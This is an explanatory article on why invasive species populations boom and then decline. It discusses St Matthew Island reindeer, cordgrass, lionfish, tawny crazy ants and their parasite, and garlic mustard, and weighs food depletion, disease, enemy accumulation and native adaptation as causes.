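All but one of the 42 survivors were female, and the one male had stunted antlers. The females were heavier than those of 1963, so they had enough to eat, but none had conceived since the crash. Klein suspected that the male was infertile. Hunger may have caused the crash, but the herd probably never recovered because it had no fertile male. It died out over the next decade or so, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*.

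### Food or weather?

Klein attributed the crash to food shortage and weather together. Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, argue that the weather alone would have been enough to cause it. A herd running out of food should rear fewer calves and shrink over several years, but this one grew by an average of 28 per cent a year between the last two counts and then lost 99 per cent of its animals in a single winter.

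They also found an apparent mistake in the original evidence. Klein reported that the number of calves per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but the 75 seems to come from a small sample that he had earlier rejected as biased, and the best figure for 1957 is also about 60. A herd can also crash without being crowded. The native Peary caribou of Bathurst Island in Arctic Canada declined by 83 per cent in the winter of 1996–97, when there were only about three animals per hundred square kilometres.

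The caribou are evidence that weather can destroy a sparse herd, but not that it would have destroyed this one if the lichen had been intact. A six-year average can hide a slowdown in the last year or two. The yearling counts, which might have revealed one, conflict, with 26 yearlings per 100 cows in Klein's 1963 field sample and about 65 among the skeletons.

The strongest evidence against weather as the sole cause comes from the two islands with the snow records, St Paul and Nunivak. Reindeer on St Paul survived the same winter well, and those on Nunivak suffered considerable losses but no general die-off. St Matthew could have had worse ice, though Miller and colleagues rightly say that nobody will ever know. But deep snow also made the missing lichen more important, because in winter the reindeer could feed only where the wind kept the ground nearly clear, and there they had ruined the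 lichen.

The weather probably determined when the herd crashed, and the loss of lichen probably made the crash much deeper. Miller and colleagues expect that food shortage would otherwise have caused a slower decline later. St Matthew is therefore good evidence that an invader can use up an accumulated food supply, but weaker evidence that this alone can cause a sudden collapse.

The decline of an earlier herd on St Paul fits the food model better. The herd peaked in 1938 at 49 reindeer per square mile, almost the same density as on St Matthew, and then took twelve years to fall nearly to zero. It lost less than 7 per cent in the first year and 36 per cent in the second. Even there, Miller and colleagues suspect that snow and ice drove the decline in the last three years, when the already sparse herd was shrinking by 68 per cent a year. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, introduced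 reindeer had apparently levelled off at about 4,000 by 1958. Klein cautions that winters there are milder, so the comparison can't separate the effects of food and weather either.

Wolves on another Alaskan island are a clearer example. Klein, in *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska*, describes how two pairs released among abundant deer in 1960 grew to 13 wolves in four years. The deer declined sharply, and by 1968 only one wolf was left. Some deer survived in rough terrain and dense cover.

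### Invaders that spoil their own habitat

An invader can also lower its carrying capacity (K) without consuming resources. If a plant gradually makes a site less suitable for itself, the harm depends on how much of the plant has grown there over the years, not just on how much is growing now. Strayer and colleagues point out that the invader never booms if the site deteriorates quickly, but booms and then busts if it deteriorates slowly.

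Smooth cordgrass (*Spartina alterniflora*), a North American salt-marsh grass, seems to make its own habitat less suitable in the Yangtze estuary. In a study covering 16 years of invasion, summarised by Strayer and colleagues, the grass grew more vigorous for about five years and then declined. Its stems trap sediment, so the ground rises and the tide covers it for less time. Dead stems also pile up because less water reaches them to wash them away. *Effects of Spartina alterniflora Invasion on Soil Respiration in the Yangtze River* supports parts of this explanation. It cites higher sedimentation in cordgrass than in two native plants, and notes that the previous year's litter can shade new growth.

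Researchers pieced together the 16-year sequence by comparing stands of different ages, which shows how a stand changes only if the old stands once resembled the young ones. The decline is also local. *Rapid Invasion of Spartina Alterniflora in the Coastal Zone of Mainland China* used satellite images to show that the grass gained about 50,000 hectares along the Chinese coast between 1990 and 2015. Chongming, in the Yangtze estuary, was one of three hotspots that each gained more than 5,000 hectares. As with pondweed, old stands can thin out while the invasion as a whole expands. Cordgrass raises the ground beneath it until the site no longer suits it, but it can keep spreading seaward as long as there are bare mudflats.

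The evidence on earthworms is thinner. Some northern forests of North America have a deep layer of leaf litter that European earthworms eat when they arrive. Strayer and colleagues mention a suggestion that the worms boom on this litter and decline once it has gone. They trace it to *Nonlinearity of effects of invasive ecosystem engineers on abiotic soil properties* (Straube, Johnson and colleagues, 2009), a study of how worms affected the soil and its small organisms in a Canadian aspen forest. *Ecosystem responses to exotic earthworm invasion in northern North American forests* (Eisenhauer, Ferlian and colleagues, 2019) also describes worms as invading in waves, but it is a research plan, and the partial recovery of soil life behind the wave is an expected result. The idea is plausible because litter that took decades to build up is the kind of stock that the food model describes, but there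 is no long series of worm counts from one place to support it.

In Iceland, the Nootka lupin (*Lupinus nootkatensis*) can decline because it enriches the soil. Bacteria in its roots take nitrogen from the air, which lets the lupin thrive on poor ground and gradually adds nitrogen to the soil. Strayer and colleagues report that cow parsley (*Anthriscus sylvestris*), another introduced plant, which needs rich soil, may then take over. When this happens, the lupin population collapses, but the native vegetation doesn't return and the extra nitrogen remains in the soil.

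### Consumers with too high an attack rate

In the reindeer and earthworm examples, the invader declines soon after its food runs out. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022), in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, propose that the decline can come years after the depletion. An invader with a high attack rate wipes out its best prey, survives on poorer prey, and disappears later when a competitor, a disease or another setback arrives. People then blame the setback, although the invader would have withstood it while its best prey remained.

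In the model, each consumer-prey pair has a scaled attack rate, H. The sum of a consumer's H values is its basic reproduction number, roughly how many offspring each individual leaves over its lifetime when prey are plentiful and competitors are absent. A consumer can invade only if this number is above 1.

For example, an invader with H = 10 for its favourite prey and H = 0.8 and 0.5 for two others has a reproduction number of 11.3. If the favourite were its only food, the invader would become scarcer as the prey did, and the prey would survive at a tenth of its original abundance. But the two minor foods keep the invader slightly more numerous than it would be on the favourite alone, and in the model this is enough to eliminate the favourite. The invader's reproduction number then falls to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Before this decline, the invader could have survived a competitor that cut its reproduction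 by a quarter, because it would still have left 8.5 offspring per individual. Now the same competitor reduces that number to just under one, and the invader dies out.

Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg ran this process over hundreds of thousands of arrivals of new species. Consumers with high attack rates established themselves more easily but disappeared sooner. They infer that consumers usually evolve moderate attack rates in their native communities, and that a harmful invader has an attack rate too high for the community it enters. They predict that the invader's population will grow fast, severely deplete its prey, stop growing or partly decline, and then fall further for an unremarkable reason or with no identifiable cause. They compare this sequence with four invasions.

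The comb jelly *Mnemiopsis leidyi* surged in the Black Sea in 1989, and anchovies declined sharply because it ate their larvae and competed with them for plankton. Its population then fell about fivefold in three years, and fell again after the arrival in 1997 of a second comb jelly that eats almost nothing but *Mnemiopsis*. This sequence is consistent with overshoot and resource depletion, but anchovy catches had recovered before the second decline, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the best food stays depleted. The specialised predator could also have caused the second decline without any earlier depletion.

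Indo-Pacific lionfish fit the early stages of overshoot well. On 64 unmanaged reefs in the Bahamas, their numbers grew by about 71 per cent a year and then levelled off for two to more than seven years. Some populations later fell by up to 99 per cent. Field experiments elsewhere confirm that lionfish can eliminate prey locally, but evidence is lacking that they declined on the same reefs where they had depleted their prey. In the Gulf of Mexico, a skin disease accompanied the decline.

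Signal crayfish were introduced into 44 Swedish lakes, and 41 per cent of the populations collapsed after an average of about eleven years. Here too the evidence of depletion comes from elsewhere, from Finnish lakes where the crayfish had depleted the small animals they eat. The depletion theory would also have to explain why most of the Swedish populations did not collapse.

Argentine ants had vanished from 40 per cent of 150 infested sites in New Zealand. A good independent clue to depletion is that these ants eat less animal prey the longer they have occupied a site. Other ant species recovered after the Argentine ants collapsed, which Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg count as further support. But other species would recover after a collapse from any cause, and the theory requires a competitor or other setback to come before the collapse.

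These four cases show that the predicted sequence can happen, but not how often, because Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg picked well-studied declines that seemed to fit. They say a careful meta-analysis is still needed. A stronger test would measure prey in many invaded sites before any decline, then check whether the invaders with the most depleted prey disappear first.

### Where depletion should not cause a bust

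Food that regrows quickly is hard to deplete. St Matthew Island had both fast-growing and slow-growing food. The reindeer grazed the summer sedges and grasses closely without doing lasting damage because these plants regrow each year, but the lichen had barely regrown by the summer of 1966, more than two years after the herd collapsed. Even when food regrows quickly, a long delay can cause population swings, but the population still has food to recover on.

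A broad diet also helps, because a consumer that runs out of one food can turn to another. This may be why Norway rats and house mice, which Klein contrasts with reindeer, have kept fairly stable numbers on many islands. In the model of Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, however, the minor foods allow a consumer to eliminate its favourite. A broad diet therefore protects an invader in the long run only if the remaining foods can support it comfortably.

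Animals that run short of food can avoid starvation if they are able to move elsewhere. Mainland caribou migrate, which spreads their grazing over a huge area, whereas the reindeer on St Matthew Island could not leave. Strayer and colleagues suggest that islands and lakes are especially prone to busts partly for this reason. But emigration helps only if animals can reach a place with better conditions. The Peary caribou of Bathurst Island could walk to other islands over the sea ice, but most of them still died.

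## Predators, parasites and diseases that catch up with the invader

An invader with plenty to eat can still go bust if something starts to kill it faster than it breeds. Invasive populations tend to begin with few natural enemies and gain predators, parasites and diseases over the years, a process known as enemy accumulation. Strayer and colleagues think this is probably the most commonly offered explanation for busts. The explanation is hard to prove because old invasions differ from young ones in many ways besides their enemies.

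### How enemies accumulate

When a few animals or seeds reach a new continent, their predators stay behind, and so do most of their parasites. The founders may happen to be uninfected, infected ones may die on the journey, and a parasite that needs a second host species may not find one on arrival. Local predators may ignore the newcomer at first, and local diseases may be unable to infect it. Its loss rate, d, is then lower than in its native range. Its birth rate, b, may also rise over generations, because individuals that use less energy on defence can put more into growth and offspring.

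The resulting boom makes the invader a better target. A local parasite that can barely infect the new host gets millions of chances, and any strain that infects it better will spread. A predator that learns to eat the invader finds food everywhere. Enemies from the native range may also arrive later, by accident or because people release them on purpose. Once an enemy can live on the invader, crowding helps the enemy spread, and d rises.

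Harris, Fogg and colleagues (2020), in *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations*, give the example of the round goby, a small European fish that invaded the Great Lakes. One year after it established there, it carried far fewer parasites than round gobies in Europe, but fifteen years later it carried about as many. This increase alone doesn't predict a bust, because a fish can carry many parasites without dying of them.

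### Why disease needs a crowd

A small model shows how the density of a population affects disease. Divide the population into S healthy hosts and I infected ones. Suppose that healthy hosts breed and crowd one another as in the logistic equation, and that infected hosts neither breed nor recover:

dS/dt = rS(1 − (S + I)/K) − cSI

dI/dt = cSI − vI

The term cSI is the number of new infections per year. It is proportional to both S and I because healthy and infected hosts meet more often when there are more of either. The constant c measures how readily the disease spreads when they meet. Infected hosts die at rate v.

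An infected host survives for 1/v years on average and infects cS others per year, so it infects cS/v others before it dies. The disease spreads if that number is above 1, which requires more than v/c healthy hosts, and fades if it is below 1.

Suppose an island can sustain 1,000 animals, r is 0.7 per year, infected animals live for three months on average (so v is 4), and c is 0.02. The threshold is then 200 healthy animals. When the island is full, each infected animal infects an average of five others. On an island that can sustain only 100 animals, each would infect an average of 0.5 others, and the disease would die out.

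On the full island, the population eventually settles at 200 healthy animals and about 27 infected ones. The disease cuts the population by 77 per cent but doesn't eliminate it, because whenever fewer than 200 healthy animals are left, it spreads too slowly to replace the infected ones that die.

The first outbreak can go much deeper than this, because animals that are already infected when the population crosses the threshold go on infecting others. If the outbreak is so quick that we can ignore births, the share s of animals that escape infection satisfies

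s = e^(−R(1 − s))

where R is the number that each infected animal infects at the start. With R = 2, about 20 per cent escape. With R = 5, only 0.7 per cent do, or seven animals out of 1,000, and seven animals can easily die out through bad luck. A disease is therefore most likely to eliminate its host if it infects nearly everyone before the deaths have thinned the population.

### Tawny crazy ants

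This seems to happen to tawny crazy ants (*Nylanderia fulva*), a South American species that has invaded Texas and other parts of the southeastern United States. An infestation can be several kilometres across, with ants climbing most of the trees. The nests form a supercolony, meaning that workers move freely between them and share food. Even ants from infestations hundreds of kilometres apart accept one another.

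In 2015, researchers described a microsporidian, a single-celled parasite related to fungi, that lives inside the cells of these ants. Nobody knows where it came from. LeBrun, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect*, followed 15 infestations over nine years, counting ants in traps each autumn and testing them for the parasite. Seven of the infestations had it from the start, and six of the other eight acquired it during the study.

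All 13 infected populations declined, and 62 per cent disappeared. The median year-to-year change was a fall of 86 per cent in infected populations and a rise of 11 per cent in uninfected ones, though the uninfected populations fluctuated a lot. Infected populations typically went from very high density to local extinction four to seven years after the parasite arrived.

Infection could still have been a symptom of some other problem, so LeBrun and colleagues introduced the parasite at two sites. They released infected workers from a distant infestation, and the resident ants accepted them as nestmates. The parasite reached its maximum spread in about 200 days at both sites. Ant numbers halved in 11 to 15 months, and the ants had disappeared from the study areas within 2.6 years. Uninfected populations monitored for a similar period did not decline overall.

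The first of these sites provides weaker evidence because some ants trapped there before the release later turned out to have light infections, so the collapse might have happened anyway. At the second site, in Austin, the team had tested ants from 106 nests on 28 occasions over three years without finding the parasite. The experiment therefore provides only one clean test, but the result agrees with the 13 natural infections, and laboratory work suggests how the parasite could cause a collapse.

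Infected workers pass the parasite to larvae, which grow into infected workers that die young. Queens rarely catch it. The ants raise almost no young from September to April, so a colony must survive about seven months with the workers it already has. In the laboratory, uninfected colony fragments took a median of 207 days to lose three-quarters of their workers. Infected fragments collected in autumn or winter took only 68 days, which would leave the queens with too few workers in spring to rear the next brood. Field counts fit this result. The median infected population was about 60 times smaller in spring than in the previous autumn, and the median growth over the summer was 8.6-fold. Together, these two field medians imply a yearly loss of about 86 per cent, the same as the figure from the autumn counts.

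The supercolonies' huge networks of nests seem to have been a weakness against this parasite. The infection spread through them to nearly every nest before the number of ants had noticeably dropped, so the shortage of hosts that usually slows a disease came too late. *Pathogens and disease defense of invasive ants*, a 2019 review, had argued that such networks would harbour many pathogens but remain resilient.

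The parasite doesn't always establish itself. LeBrun's table of attempts in *The intersection of social organization and pathogen biology in an invasive ant* shows that all six rounds of releases in 2018 and 2019 failed. Later experiments, described in the University of Texas at Austin's *Destroying Crazy Ant Nest Structure Makes Them Vulnerable to Pathogens*, gave a reason. Infected workers drift to the edge of the nest, avoid other ants and take up jobs such as removing corpses, which keeps them away from the larvae. This protected the brood in nests with several chambers but not in single-chamber laboratory boxes. The team now tears a nest apart before releasing infected ants, so that all the ants have to move to a new nest together, and LeBrun reports that introductions have become very reliable. Because the parasite never established itself in the populations where releases failed, those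 failures aren't evidence against it as a cause of collapse, but they do suggest that an infestation can escape it for years by luck.

### Lionfish in the Gulf of Mexico

The evidence that disease reduced lionfish in the northern Gulf of Mexico is much less direct. The fish first appeared there in 2010 and soon crowded artificial reefs. In August 2017, divers began bringing up lionfish with open sores that exposed the muscle. Harris and colleagues found sores on 395 of the 988 fish examined that month, or 40 per cent. The share fell to 14 per cent by December and was below 3 per cent for most of 2018.

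Lionfish numbers fell over roughly the same period. Harris and colleagues counted the fish with an underwater vehicle and reported declines of 77 to 79 per cent on the most crowded artificial reefs and 75 per cent on natural ones. Some of these figures exaggerate the decline because they start from a high count. The 77 per cent decline on reefs off Escambia County is measured from a November 2017 survey that covered only half the usual reefs and found about 32 fish per 100 square metres. It would be 61 per cent if measured from June 2016, when the survey found 19. The decline off neighbouring Okaloosa County is better supported, because six surveys in a row had found between 22 and 27 fish per 100 square metres before the number dropped to 6.

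The most crowded reefs lost the most fish, as expected if the disease depends on high population density. But food shortage would also hit crowded reefs hardest, and nobody has identified a pathogen. The timing also fits disease poorly, because numbers off Okaloosa more than halved between March and October 2018, when very few fish had sores. The outbreak may have contributed to this decline by reducing breeding the summer before. Ulcerated females weighed 9 per cent less than healthy ones of the same length, and in May 2018 the share of young fish in the catch was 84 per cent lower than in May 2014. A hurricane in September 2017 had also chilled the bottom water by more than 11°C. Fishing is an unlikely cause, since one model suggested that catches would have to rise about a hundredfold from their 2015 level to reduce the regional population substantially.

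Lionfish also declined elsewhere without an obvious link to the sores. The steep declines on Bahamian reefs mentioned earlier began before anyone had reported the disease, and nobody had been removing lionfish from that remote area (Benkwitt 2017, *Is the lionfish invasion waning?*). Off the Atlantic coast of the southeastern United States, numbers began to fall in 2017. North Carolina Sea Grant's *Have lionfish numbers peaked on the East Coast?* attributes that decline to crowding.

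The Atlantic decline has since reversed. *Relative abundance of select reef fishes from Southeast Reef Fish Survey*, by Bacheler and Bubley, gives a yearly index from underwater video, scaled so that the average for 2011 to 2023 is 1. The index fell from 1.52 in 2017 to 0.64 in 2019, then rose to 1.43 in 2023.

The Gulf has no comparable recent series. Young fish were back to their usual share of the catch by October 2018, which Harris and colleagues took as a possible first sign of recovery. UF/IFAS's *Northwest Florida Regional Lionfish Workshop Notes* (2024) record that sores were still occurring, with their cause still unknown, and that divers thought numbers might be rising, but give no new densities. Divers removed more than 36,000 lionfish in Florida's 2026 contest (Bayles 2026, *Lionfish Challenge rids Florida waters of more than 36,000 of the venomous*). The fish are clearly still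 plentiful in the state, though a contest total depends on how many divers take part and how hard they look.

### Grasses and soil

Plants can't move away from their enemies, and fungi can build up around their roots for years. *Microstegium vimineum*, an Asian grass first collected in Tennessee in 1919, now covers the floor of many forests in the eastern United States. Researchers have found fungal diseases that weaken it there. Cunard and Lankau (2017) asked whether the grass does worse in places it invaded long ago in *Declining survival across invasion history for Microstegium vimineum*.

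Researchers chose 12 sites with estimated invasion ages of about 11 to 49 years and marked out 88 plots of one square metre. They tagged five plants in each plot in May 2012 and checked in September which were still alive. In plots where the grass was sparse, fewer plants survived at the older sites, but in dense plots survival didn't depend on the age of the invasion.

This is nearly the opposite of what the disease model would suggest, since disease should do most harm in dense stands. Cunard and Lankau had also expected crowding to become more harmful with time. The fungi in the roots differed between older and younger sites, but the study didn't test whether they were killing the plants. The site ages are also rough, because Cunard and Lankau estimated them from dated museum specimens collected across the region. The typical error of that method was about 16 years, which is large compared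 with the 38-year range of ages. If the pattern is real, old stands may persist where they are thick but recover poorly once something has thinned them.

Other researchers study the soil directly by growing a plant in both live and sterilised soil. If the plant grows worse in the live soil, organisms there are doing it more harm than good, and the soil feedback is negative. *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2015), an editorial on soil microbes and plant invasions, cites Diez and colleagues (2010), who found that the feedbacks of introduced plants in New Zealand became more negative the longer the plants had been there, as expected if enemies accumulate over time. The editorial also describes a suggestion that some invaders benefit from local pathogens at first, because the pathogens do more harm to neighbouring native seedlings, but lose this advantage when the pathogens specialise on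 the new host.

The pattern isn't universal. In the Netherlands, Speek and colleagues could not confirm that soil feedback was related to how long an introduced plant had been locally dominant. Comparisons of many species are also hard to interpret, because people introduced different sorts of plants two centuries ago than they have recently. A plant that grows 20 per cent less in a pot may not decline in the field, because its neighbours there have enemies too.

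### Deaths that don't reduce the population

Zebra mussels in the Hudson River show how much extra mortality an invader can withstand. Young mussels kept replacing the dead even after yearly mortality rose from 46 per cent to more than 99 per cent. For every 100 mussels, about 99 young then had to settle each year, up from 46. That is roughly double, a small increase for an animal whose females can release hundreds of thousands of eggs.

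When more adults die, the young that settle may also find more room and food, which partly makes up for the loss. The age of the mussels did change. At an annual survival rate of 54 per cent, nearly a third of them live through two years, whereas at 1 per cent only one in 10,000 does. This would help explain the shift in body size mentioned earlier.

Harris and colleagues recount that the myxoma virus in the 1950s and rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in 1995 each reduced the density of Australian rabbits by more than 90 per cent. Each time, the virus and the rabbits then evolved in response to each other, and the rabbit population recovered. Both diseases still cause outbreaks, whose severity varies greatly from place to place and season to season.

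The first fall in numbers is a poor guide to the disease's long-run effect, because both the host and the virus can evolve. In the model, if surviving animals pass on a partial resistance that cuts the transmission rate, c, from 0.02 to 0.005, the disease needs 800 healthy hosts instead of 200. The population then settles at about 825, close to the 1,000 it would reach without the disease. The virus may also evolve into strains that more animals survive, which the model leaves out.

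### When the decline lasts

Resistance can evolve only if some animals survive and differ genetically from those that died. Australia's large rabbit population had many survivors and plenty of genetic variation. The crazy ants in the United States are genetically very similar, and in many infestations the parasite left no survivors. Low genetic diversity doesn't guarantee that a population will die out, since lionfish in the western Atlantic also have little diversity and are still there.

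Isolation is probably just as important. Female crazy ants don't fly, and an infestation expands by at most about 200 metres a year unless people carry the ants further. The next infestation is usually many kilometres away, so few healthy ants arrive to replace the dead. Lionfish larvae, by contrast, drift on ocean currents, so a reef that loses its adults can receive young from unaffected reefs. This is one reason Harris and colleagues thought a single permanent crash was unlikely.

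Even the ant collapses may not be permanent. At Whirlpool Cave in Austin, where the team introduced the parasite in 2017, nobody could find the ants by 2020. LeBrun reports that they later reappeared in the area, but were infected and declining. For a decline to last, the enemy has to remain after its host becomes scarce, or the host has to be gone for good. A parasite can remain by travelling with the few survivors, as it apparently did here. A predator such as the blue crab can remain because it eats other things, and a soil fungus can sometimes live on related native plants. A disease that depends entirely on a dense population of the invader is more likely to disappear, and the invader can then boom again without it.

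People also keep carrying the ants to new places, where an infestation can expand for years before the parasite reaches it.

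## Native adaptation and displacement by later invaders

An invader's numbers or impact can also fall without a new disease or predator. Native species may learn or evolve to cope with the invader, it may lose the trait that gave it an advantage, or a later arrival may outcompete it. Native adaptation often makes an invader less harmful without making it rarer, whereas a later arrival can nearly eliminate the invader but leave the damage as bad as before.

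### Snakes, bugs and fish

Cane toads, introduced to Australia in 1935, are poisonous enough to kill most snakes that eat them. A snake with a small head relative to its body is safer because it can swallow only small toads, which carry less poison. For *Adapting to an invasive species* (2004), Ben Phillips and Richard Shine measured specimens of four snake species collected over more than eighty years. In the two species at high risk from toads, populations that had lived among toads longer had smaller gapes and longer bodies. The two species at low risk showed no consistent change.

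Phillips and Shine later found that black snakes from areas with toads were also more resistant to the poison and less willing to eat toads. They could not teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toads, and repeated small doses of poison did not increase the snakes' resistance, so the differences had probably evolved. These changes protect the snakes but don't reduce toad numbers, and if anything, snakes that refuse toads kill fewer of them.

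Adaptation by a native species is more likely to reduce an invader's numbers when the native eats the invader. Soapberry bugs pierce fruit with a long beak to eat the seeds. Scott Carroll and colleagues reported in *And the Beak Shall Inherit* (2005) that an Australian soapberry bug had evolved a longer beak since it began feeding on balloon vine, an introduced plant with large, inflated fruits. The longer-beaked bugs attacked the vine's seeds at nearly twice the rate. This lowers the vine's birth rate, b, but the vine becomes rarer only if too few seedlings remain to fill the available ground.

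Native species can adapt to an invader faster by learning than by evolving, because learning doesn't need several generations. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mediterranean fish that learn to eat an invasive seaweed.

### Plants that live with garlic mustard

Garlic mustard (*Alliaria petiolata*) is a European herb that botanists first identified in North America in the 1860s, on Long Island. It now grows densely in many forests. Its roots and leaves contain glucosinolates, the compounds that make mustard and horseradish taste sharp. In the soil, these can kill fungi that supply native plants with water and nutrients. Garlic mustard doesn't use such fungi, so killing them can harm neighbouring plants with little effect on its own supply of water and nutrients.

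Some native plants have become more resistant to garlic mustard. The University of Georgia's *Study provides first evidence of coevolution between invasive, native species* describes three years of experiments in five states by the ecologist Richard Lankau. He found that clearweed (*Pilea pumila*), a native herb of the same forests, resisted garlic mustard's main toxin better where the two species had lived together for longer. He then planted clearweed from every site at every other site. Resistant plants did best in heavily invaded places, wherever they came from, but did worse than less resistant ones where there was little or no garlic mustard.

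Resistance therefore has a drawback, and clearweed would probably lose some of its resistance if garlic mustard became scarce. Lankau (2013) reports in *Species invasion alters local adaptation to soil communities in a native plant* that clearweed is poorly adapted to its local soil organisms at recently invaded sites but well adapted at sites invaded earlier.

These results show that garlic mustard does less harm to clearweed over time, but not that clearweed reduces garlic mustard. An experiment on two grasses by Germain and colleagues, described in *Alien plant fitness is limited by functional trade‐offs* (Brendel, Schurr and Sheppard, 2023), provides better evidence of an effect on the invader. Populations of soft brome, an invasive grass, grew more slowly when competing with a native fescue from places where the two had lived together than with fescue from uninvaded places.

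Not every native species adapts. Brendel and colleagues also cite work on two native American grasses exposed to the same invasive knapweed. Plants of one species survived better if they came from invaded land, while the other species showed no difference. *Responses of a native plant species from invaded and uninvaded areas* lists conditions that help native species adapt. The native population needs enough genetic variation, and the invader has to affect survival or breeding strongly and consistently. Little pollen or seed should arrive from uninvaded populations, because their genes dilute any resistance.

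### Garlic mustard becomes less toxic

Lankau, Nuzzo and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary limits ameliorate the negative impact of an invasive plant*, found that garlic mustard itself has changed, making less toxin at sites it invaded long ago. According to the University of Illinois, they collected seeds from 44 locations, estimated each population's age from old herbarium specimens, and raised the plants in one greenhouse so that differences between sites could not directly affect the results. Plants from populations more than 30 years old made less toxin than those from populations less than 20 years old.

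The team then grew garlic mustard in woodland soil, removed it, and planted native trees in the same pots. The trees grew best where the garlic mustard had come from older populations.

The likely reason older populations make less toxin is that producing it takes resources and helps only against plants that depend on the fungi. Once garlic mustard has displaced most of those plants, it competes mainly with other garlic mustard, and individuals that make less toxin can put more resources into growth. Populations of similar age were not especially closely related genetically, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that a less toxic strain founded the older ones.

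Lankau reports in *Interpopulation variation in allelopathic traits informs restoration of invaded landscapes* that the age of a garlic mustard population explains only about 30 per cent of the variation in toxins among populations. He planted 128 red oak seedlings at eight invaded sites in Illinois, where garlic mustard had been present for an estimated 22 to 48 years. The oaks grew faster at the older, less toxic sites.

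But garlic mustard was more abundant at those older sites. It covered 65 per cent of the ground at the two oldest and an average of 36 per cent at the four youngest. Its roots contained about 1.9 micromoles of toxin per gram at the oldest sites and 3.2 at the youngest. Multiplying cover by concentration gives nearly the same amount of toxin per area of ground at both groups of sites, so the toxin alone may not explain why the oaks did better. The soil organisms may also have recovered. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* reports that garlic mustard reduces the variety of soil microbes at first, but that this variety recovers after long exposure.

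Lankau, Nuzzo and colleagues also used surveys from across Illinois, which showed garlic mustard spreading more slowly and native plants increasing at sites invaded longer ago. This is encouraging, but slower growth isn't a bust, and any invader's growth slows as it nears its carrying capacity, whether or not it has evolved.

Evidence of actual population declines came later. Blossey, Nuzzo and colleagues (2021), in *Residence time determines invasiveness and performance of garlic mustard*, followed permanent plots in eastern North America and projected how fast each population would grow. The projected growth rates were initially high enough for populations to expand, but later dropped, at most sites below the level needed to replace the plants that died. The suggested cause is negative soil feedback, the build-up of harmful soil organisms described earlier. The declines in garlic mustard's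 toxicity and abundance may therefore have different causes.

How much the toxins ever mattered is also uncertain. Rodgers, Scanga and colleagues (2022), in *Where Is Garlic Mustard?*, point out that researchers often can't detect the compounds in soil beneath the plants, and that other differences between sites confound the field studies. Deer seem to help garlic mustard a great deal, because they eat its native neighbours and mostly leave it alone. Where managers have reduced the number of deer or fenced them out, garlic mustard has declined. Researchers comparing old and young sites could therefore mistake the effects of a change in deer numbers for evolution.

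Invaders can also evolve to become more troublesome. For example, Lankau notes that cane toads at the leading edge of their Australian invasion have longer legs and travel farther in a night than toads in areas invaded earlier. Garlic mustard's decline in toxicity may not last, since the plant makes more toxin where there are more native plants. If native plants return, natural selection may favour toxic mustard plants again.

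### Do native communities usually catch up?

A few well-studied pairs of species can't show how often native communities become better at resisting invaders. Sheppard and colleagues looked for a general pattern in 240 experiments on introduced plants. Each experiment compared how an introduced plant performed with and without native competitors or enemies, or among many native species and among few. To combine results measured in different units, they calculated for each comparison

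g = (mean with natives − mean without natives) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. A negative g means that the native community held the invader back, which ecologists call biotic resistance. The average was −0.77. If the weights of similar plants had a standard deviation of 10 grams, the introduced plants would weigh 7.7 grams less, on average, when natives were present.

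Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether g depended on how long each species had been in the region, which ranged from 6 to 523 years. They fitted a curve with a squared term, which allows resistance to fall and then rise, or the reverse. Resistance weakened with residence time up to roughly 200 years and strengthened after that. If the curve applied to individual species, a plant that arrived in 1950 would meet the weakest resistance in about 2150.

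The curve is not firmly established. The squared term had a P value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, although a related test gave 0.048. Differences between habitats might also have produced the bend. The curve compares species that arrived at different times instead of following the same species for 200 years, and, as with the soil studies, these may have been different kinds of plants from the start.

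Even if resistance eventually strengthens, the invader's numbers will not necessarily fall, because a plant that grows less in a plot may still produce enough seeds to replace itself. Only eight of the 240 experiments measured population growth. Most measured how large or abundant the introduced plants became, and the median experiment lasted 28 weeks.

Sheppard and colleagues also built a model that helps explain why resistance might weaken first. It has 30 types of invader that differ in growth rate, r, and 30 types of native enemy that differ in attack rate, a. A type that grows faster than average makes up a larger share of the population each year, so the average shifts towards it. Their equations imply that

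dr̄/dt ≈ V_I (while the invader is scarce)

dā/dt = cIV_N

where r̄ and ā are the averages, V_I and V_N are the variances among types, I is the total number of invaders, and c measures how efficiently the enemies turn eaten invaders into offspring. The invader's average growth rate begins to rise immediately. The natives' average attack rate rises in proportion to I, so it hardly changes until the boom is well under way. The invader climbs nearly to its carrying capacity and later settles at a lower level, as more effective enemies become common.

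The second equation also implies that native adaptation slows as the invader becomes rarer, so adaptation is more likely to reduce an invader to a lower plateau than to eliminate it. But the model cannot support the figure of 200 years because its time units are arbitrary, and it describes enemies rather than competitors.

### An experiment with a naive community

Brendel and colleagues tested competition directly, using 40 annual species from the daisy family that had been in Germany for between 32 and about 12,000 years. The oldest are natives that arrived after the last ice age. The team sowed 20 seeds of one species in each large pot, then estimated how many seeds the plants had produced by the end of the season. Some pots contained no other species. Others also contained 12 grassland species native to central Europe, which had potentially lived alongside the 40 species for as long as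 those had been in Germany. A third set instead contained 12 closely related prairie species from North America, which had never lived alongside any of the 40.

Central European and prairie plant communities both reduced the newcomers' population growth strongly and by similar amounts. If central European plants had gradually adapted to the newcomers, only they should have suppressed the long-established species more than the recent ones. Species with long residence times instead tended to do slightly worse in both communities, which suggests that they were weaker competitors to begin with.

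The prairie plants make this experiment useful because they provide a comparison that an earlier one by Sheppard and Schurr lacked. Sheppard and Schurr had found that a native community suppressed long-established species more, and they took this as a sign that resistance builds up. Brendel and colleagues would have seen much the same trend if they had used only European plants, and might have drawn the same conclusion.

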